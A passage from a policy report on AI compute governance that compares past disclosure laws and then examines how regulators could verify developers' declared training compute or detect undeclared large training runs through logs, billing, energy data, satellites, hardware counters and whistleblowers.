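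A few businesses could apply a similar sanction to AI. Cloud companies could refuse to sell a model whose developer hadn't published a transparency report, and large customers or insurers could ask for one before signing a contract. But the largest cloud companies also develop AI models or invest in companies that do, so they are less independent than a journal editor. The sanction also wouldn't affect models that a developer keeps for its own staff.

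### Modern slavery statements

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 shows how a binding law can fail when it has almost no means of enforcement. Companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement describing what they have done about forced labour in their operations and supply chains, or saying that they have done nothing. A director must sign the statement, and the company must link to it from its website.

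The government suggested topics for the statement but didn't make them compulsory. It published no official list of the companies covered and set no common deadline. The Home Secretary could ask a court to order a company to publish, but an independent review in 2019 found that no one had used this power. The review cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered weren't complying at all.

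The 40% figure is uncertain because nobody knew exactly which companies the law covered. Charities and researchers had to search thousands of websites for statements and guess each company's turnover. In 2021 the government opened a central register, but companies didn't have to use it.

The gender pay law applies to many of the same companies, and it reached full compliance in its first year. Pay gaps are easier to report on, since an employer can calculate them from its own payroll, while a retailer may have thousands of suppliers abroad. That difficulty might explain why statements about suppliers are vague, but not why so many are missing, since a company can meet the requirement in an afternoon by publishing a statement that it has done nothing.

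A statement also gives readers little basis for judging whether a company is doing better than its rivals. One company may describe a training course and another a factory audit, and neither has to report the results. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish under California's law have the same problem.

### Which features go with compliance?

Five features of disclosure rules seem to matter: a list of who must file, a fixed filing deadline, a public record of who has failed to file, a penalty that regulators enforce, and data in a comparable form.

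| Scheme | List of those covered | Fixed date | Public can see who hasn't filed | Penalty in use | Comparable data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, Act, Report | Signatories only | No | Partly | None | No | Four of more than 200 published pay figures |
| UK gender pay law | Yes, from the government | Yes | Mostly | Threat of court action against every late employer | Yes | Roughly 85% on time, then 100% |
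| US trial results law | Registered trials | A year after each trial's primary completion | Yes | Large fines available, but few notices | Yes | 41% on time, 64% including late reports |
| Medical journals' rule | No | Before the first patient enrols | Partly | Refusal to publish, applied unevenly | Yes | Registrations up 73% in five months |
| Modern Slavery Act | No | No | No | None used | No | About 60% |

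Five cases can't show how much each feature contributes, particularly because the gender pay law has all of them. The percentages also measure different things. The 60% for modern slavery includes any statement, while the 41% for trials includes only full results posted on time. The 60% is more fairly compared with the 64% of trials that reported at any time, which is nearly the same.

That is surprising, since the trial law is much better designed, with a deadline for each report, a public register and a standard format. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* even lists overdue trials by sponsor, because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. So good design and bad publicity aren't enough when the regulator rarely acts. Publicity probably works better on famous companies than on small biotechs and university departments.

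Experience with the gender pay law suggests that a regulator doesn't have to impose fines if it contacts everyone who is late and people believe it will take further action. The chemical weapons inspectors and the British defence contracts regulator also follow up missing or faulty reports. The gender pay regulator had about 1,500 late employers to chase, while an AI regulator would have perhaps a few dozen developers to watch and could telephone each of them.

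A regulator would first need to know which companies to contact, and the lists of filers planned in New York and Illinois won't show which companies should have filed but didn't. It could instead use company accounts, chip purchases and outside estimates of training compute to list the companies that might be covered, then ask each one to file or explain why it is exempt.

A fixed date is harder to set for AI because developers train and release models at different times. If a company files nothing in an ordinary month, it could have nothing to report or it could be ignoring the law. A yearly return would solve this by requiring every company on the list to state by 31 January how many runs above the threshold it started in the previous year, even if it started none. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule included a weaker version of this requirement.

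The return could also include the compute used in the company's largest run, rounded to two significant digits. Officials could then compare companies directly and notice a wrong figure more easily than they could notice an error in a written description. For example, journalists spotted statistically improbable gaps in the early gender pay filings, and some of the employers corrected their figures.

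## Could anyone tell if a large training run went unreported?

Outsiders can often tell that a company has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but they cannot reliably tell whether it carried one out. In their report for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish checking the compute figure a developer has declared, which is mostly accounting, from finding a run it never declared, which is closer to intelligence work.

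An official can check a figure only if someone has declared one, which the EU requires above its threshold and the American states don't.

### Checking a declared figure

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer declares 8 × 10^25 for a model that took 1.2 × 10^26. The developer trained the model, which has 400 billion active parameters, on 50 trillion tokens, using 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 70 days at 40% utilisation. It tells the regulator that the run lasted 47 days and used 33 trillion tokens. An auditor could test those figures in five steps.

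1. **Compare the two standard estimates.** The declared chips and days give about 8 × 10^25, and so do the declared parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This step catches careless mistakes and crude lies, but a developer that changes both sets of inputs will pass.
2. **Read the chip logs.** The software that assigns work to chips records which ones ran and for how long. Complete logs would show 84 million chip-hours instead of the declared 56 million. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills provide a second copy that the developer can't edit. But the developer could admit to all 70 days and claim 27% utilisation, which is within the normal range and again gives about 8 × 10^25. The auditor would then need records of how many tokens the chips processed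 per second.
3. **Check the energy use.** According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. The declared run would have used about 73 gigawatt-hours and the real one about 109. The electricity company's meter is harder to falsify than the developer's own logs. But the extra energy shows only that the chips were on, and the developer can say they were serving customers.
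4. **Inspect the model and the data.** An auditor with access to the model can count its parameters, so its size is hard to understate. The dataset is weaker evidence because a developer can train on the same text more than once. A dataset of 33 trillion tokens, used one and a half times, supplies the real total.
5. **Account for the rest of the chips' time.** The developer has to explain what its chips did during the 28 million chip-hours after the run supposedly ended. If they were answering customers' questions, there should be records of the traffic and the revenue.

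The fifth step is the most useful, because the developer would have to invent weeks of business to support its story. It works less well for a company that runs its own data centre. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that such a developer could misstate how much of its compute goes to training. A cloud company might notice from the network connections that all the chips were working on one job, but no outsider sees the connections in a developer's own data centre.

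If the auditor saw original records, these checks would probably expose a declared figure that is a third too low, as in this example. They would be much less likely to expose a developer that used 1.05 × 10^26 and declared 9.5 × 10^25, because breakdowns, repeated calculations and ordinary errors in the utilisation figure could explain the difference.

The auditor's access matters more than the number of documents. The AI Office can already ask for the inputs to both estimates and for energy figures. But Erben and colleagues concede that comparing documents from the same developer can't detect fraud. Detecting it would take direct access to the hardware, by the authority or a third party it trusts.

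They also suggest a check that needs no records from the developer. Since more compute usually brings better performance, a regulator could estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. If a model scored far above others of its declared size, the regulator would have reason to question the developer. A high score wouldn't prove that the developer lied, however, because better methods or distillation from a larger model could produce the same result.

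### Finding a run that nobody declared

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours and 91 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A larger cluster finishes sooner but draws more power while it runs.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 65 MW | 59 days |
| 38,000 | 49 MW | 77 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 293 days |

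Newer chips do more work for each unit of energy, so the same run leaves a smaller trace every year.

**Cloud companies** are the easiest source because they already record who uses their chips for billing. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer would pay about $140 million for this run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total compute from allocation, billing and usage records, and report it twice a year to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to accredited auditors. Any customer above 10^26 operations would stand out, though possibly months after its run had finished.

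A customer's total compute is only an upper limit on the size of a training run, since it also includes compute used to run finished models. Software can help distinguish training from running finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work.

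Cloud reports would miss any company that trains in its own data centre. If a customer divides a run among several providers, each sees only part of it, so someone has to combine their reports. Some of the largest cloud companies also train frontier models and would be reporting on themselves. A European rule would also be limited because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures they have declared.

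**Records of chip sales** also cover privately owned data centres, and very few companies make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. The paper estimates that, after more tracing, around a million chips might still have no known owner. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500 H100s, so a million H100-speed chips would be enough for about 30 such runs at once. Sales records would give officials a good list of the companies able to do such a run, but wouldn't show which of them had done one.

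Satellite images can help find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs an unusually large cooling plant for its size. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis, in which a classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and none below. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would take about a year at 10 MW, but developers usually finish in two to four months. Finishing that quickly at a single site would take more power, so the building should be detectable in satellite images unless the owner has gone to some trouble to hide it.

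Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night, and some of them use as much as 500 MW. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining images, including infrared ones, with records from the suppliers of specialised equipment, news reports and inspections of suspicious sites.

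**A power meter at a known site** can record rapid changes in demand that a monthly bill doesn't show. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method for finding that rhythm. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

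The result is promising, but the readings were simulated. A 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at a site that did no training, so inspectors would have to look for a pattern over several hours. The method can't distinguish a 10^26 FLOP run from a much smaller one, and some other repetitive work produces a similar rhythm.

Training spread over several sites is harder to detect with any of these sources, because each site draws less power, holds fewer chips, and may belong to a different company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can work for the largest runs, so for now this is a bigger problem at low thresholds than at 10^26.

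A more immediate problem is that a company could use a cluster it already owns. If it had 100,000 chips that normally serve customers and demand fell, it could complete the run in 29 days without buying more chips or constructing a building. Satellite images and sales records would show nothing new, and the electricity bill might barely change. Only usage logs, a suitable meter or an employee could reveal the run.

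### Reporting by data centre

Governments could learn where the large clusters are by asking their operators, as the 2023 executive order did. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, now before Congress, would do something similar for environmental reasons. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the bill in June. Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day.

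The bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI equipment and has a capacity or peak load above 50 MW. The operator would report the facility's environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, and the public could read everything except confidential commercial information. If a report was more than six months late, the EPA could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay, though the bill names no amount. A 2024 version would have created only a voluntary reporting system, with no power threshold and no penalties.

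The reports would give AI regulators a public list of the largest sites, but they wouldn't identify training runs. A 50 MW data centre running all year uses 438 gigawatt-hours, enough for nearly five runs of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. Its environmental report would look much the same whether that energy went to training runs or other work. The 50 MW threshold is also slightly too high to cover every site capable of such a run, since a cluster just below it could finish one in 11 weeks.

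Such reports would be much more useful if each data centre operator also stated how many chips it had and what share of their time went to training. Officials could then compare the answer with the training runs that developers had declared at that site. If an operator reported 200 million chip-hours of training and developers had declared only 60 million there, the operator would have to explain the difference. Experiments and small runs might account for much of it, but officials would know which site to ask about. Data centres are also easier to track than training runs because they stay in one place for years and need permits and grid connections.

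### Which technical checks exist today?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, sorts 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of AI chips by how ready they are. The table gives examples relevant to unreported runs.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, on-site inspection |
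| Needs more engineering | Identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of chips, software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several parties approve it |

Most of the methods that would measure a run directly are in the third row. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner might be able to falsify them. A trustworthy version would need new or modified hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor that attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result, recording the compute behind it. Adding up the receipts back to the model's random starting point would give its total training compute. This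 would also work for a run split into stages or spread over several sites, as long as all the chips had the new processor.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began now, the counters would become common between about 2032 and 2034. Older chips without them could still train models.

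According to the paper, the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme all lack an independent technical check on reported compute. None of them provides a way to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run, either. New chips would help, but they aren't the only thing missing. A government could begin with billing records and inspections, which are usable now.

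### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what the company was trying to do, which no meter or satellite can. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes weeks and costs a great deal, so engineers, data-centre staff and accountants are likely to know about it. An employee could also tell inspectors which building to visit and which logs to request, making every other check easier.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues recommend secure, anonymous channels for employees of both developers and cloud companies. An engineer may know about a run but not whether the company has reported it, because the notices are confidential. Such channels would still help, because the AI Office could check its own files for a notice.

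Whistleblower protection is weaker in the United States. California's SB 53 offers narrow protections that may not cover the people who operate the cluster. More fundamentally, no state requires notice of a training run, so an employee who revealed a secret run wouldn't necessarily be exposing a breach of the law. Employees are also unlikely to come forward if the project is small and its staff support the secrecy, or if they work for a government that punishes leaks.

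### Does a duty matter if nobody can detect a breach?

The deterrent effect of a fine depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that chance is 5%. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, so the expected fine for hiding a run would be up to $30 million. If a law applied California's maximum fine of $1 million to unreported runs, the expected fine would be at most $50,000, or about half an hour of rent for 50,000 chips. A rule with a small fine and no system for detecting unreported runs might therefore deter a determined company no more than a voluntary code does.

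Most companies don't calculate this way, though. Under a voluntary code, a manager can legally decide not to report a run, but under a binding rule the same decision requires lawyers, engineers and executives to take part in a breach and keep quiet about it for years, even if they fall out with the company. That is a big risk to take to avoid filing a short, confidential form. Evasion becomes more tempting if reporting also triggers expensive duties, which is another reason to keep the notification threshold separate from the heavier requirements.

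Penalties for false statements strengthen a reporting rule only if the company has to make a statement. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But a company that files nothing has made no false statement, and can later say it misread the rule or miscounted its operations.

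Requiring companies to file a yearly return, even if they have no runs to report, would remove that excuse. A named executive would have to state that the company had trained nothing above the threshold, and an employee who knew otherwise could compare that statement with the logs. If the statement was false, the executive would face personal consequences, which may matter more than a fine the company can easily afford.

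A binding rule would probably work well for large commercial developers, even without new chips, if it included a return like this, protection for whistleblowers and a right to inspect original records. It would be much less effective against a secretive laboratory with loyal staff and its own data centre, and almost useless against one that a foreign government was helping to hide.
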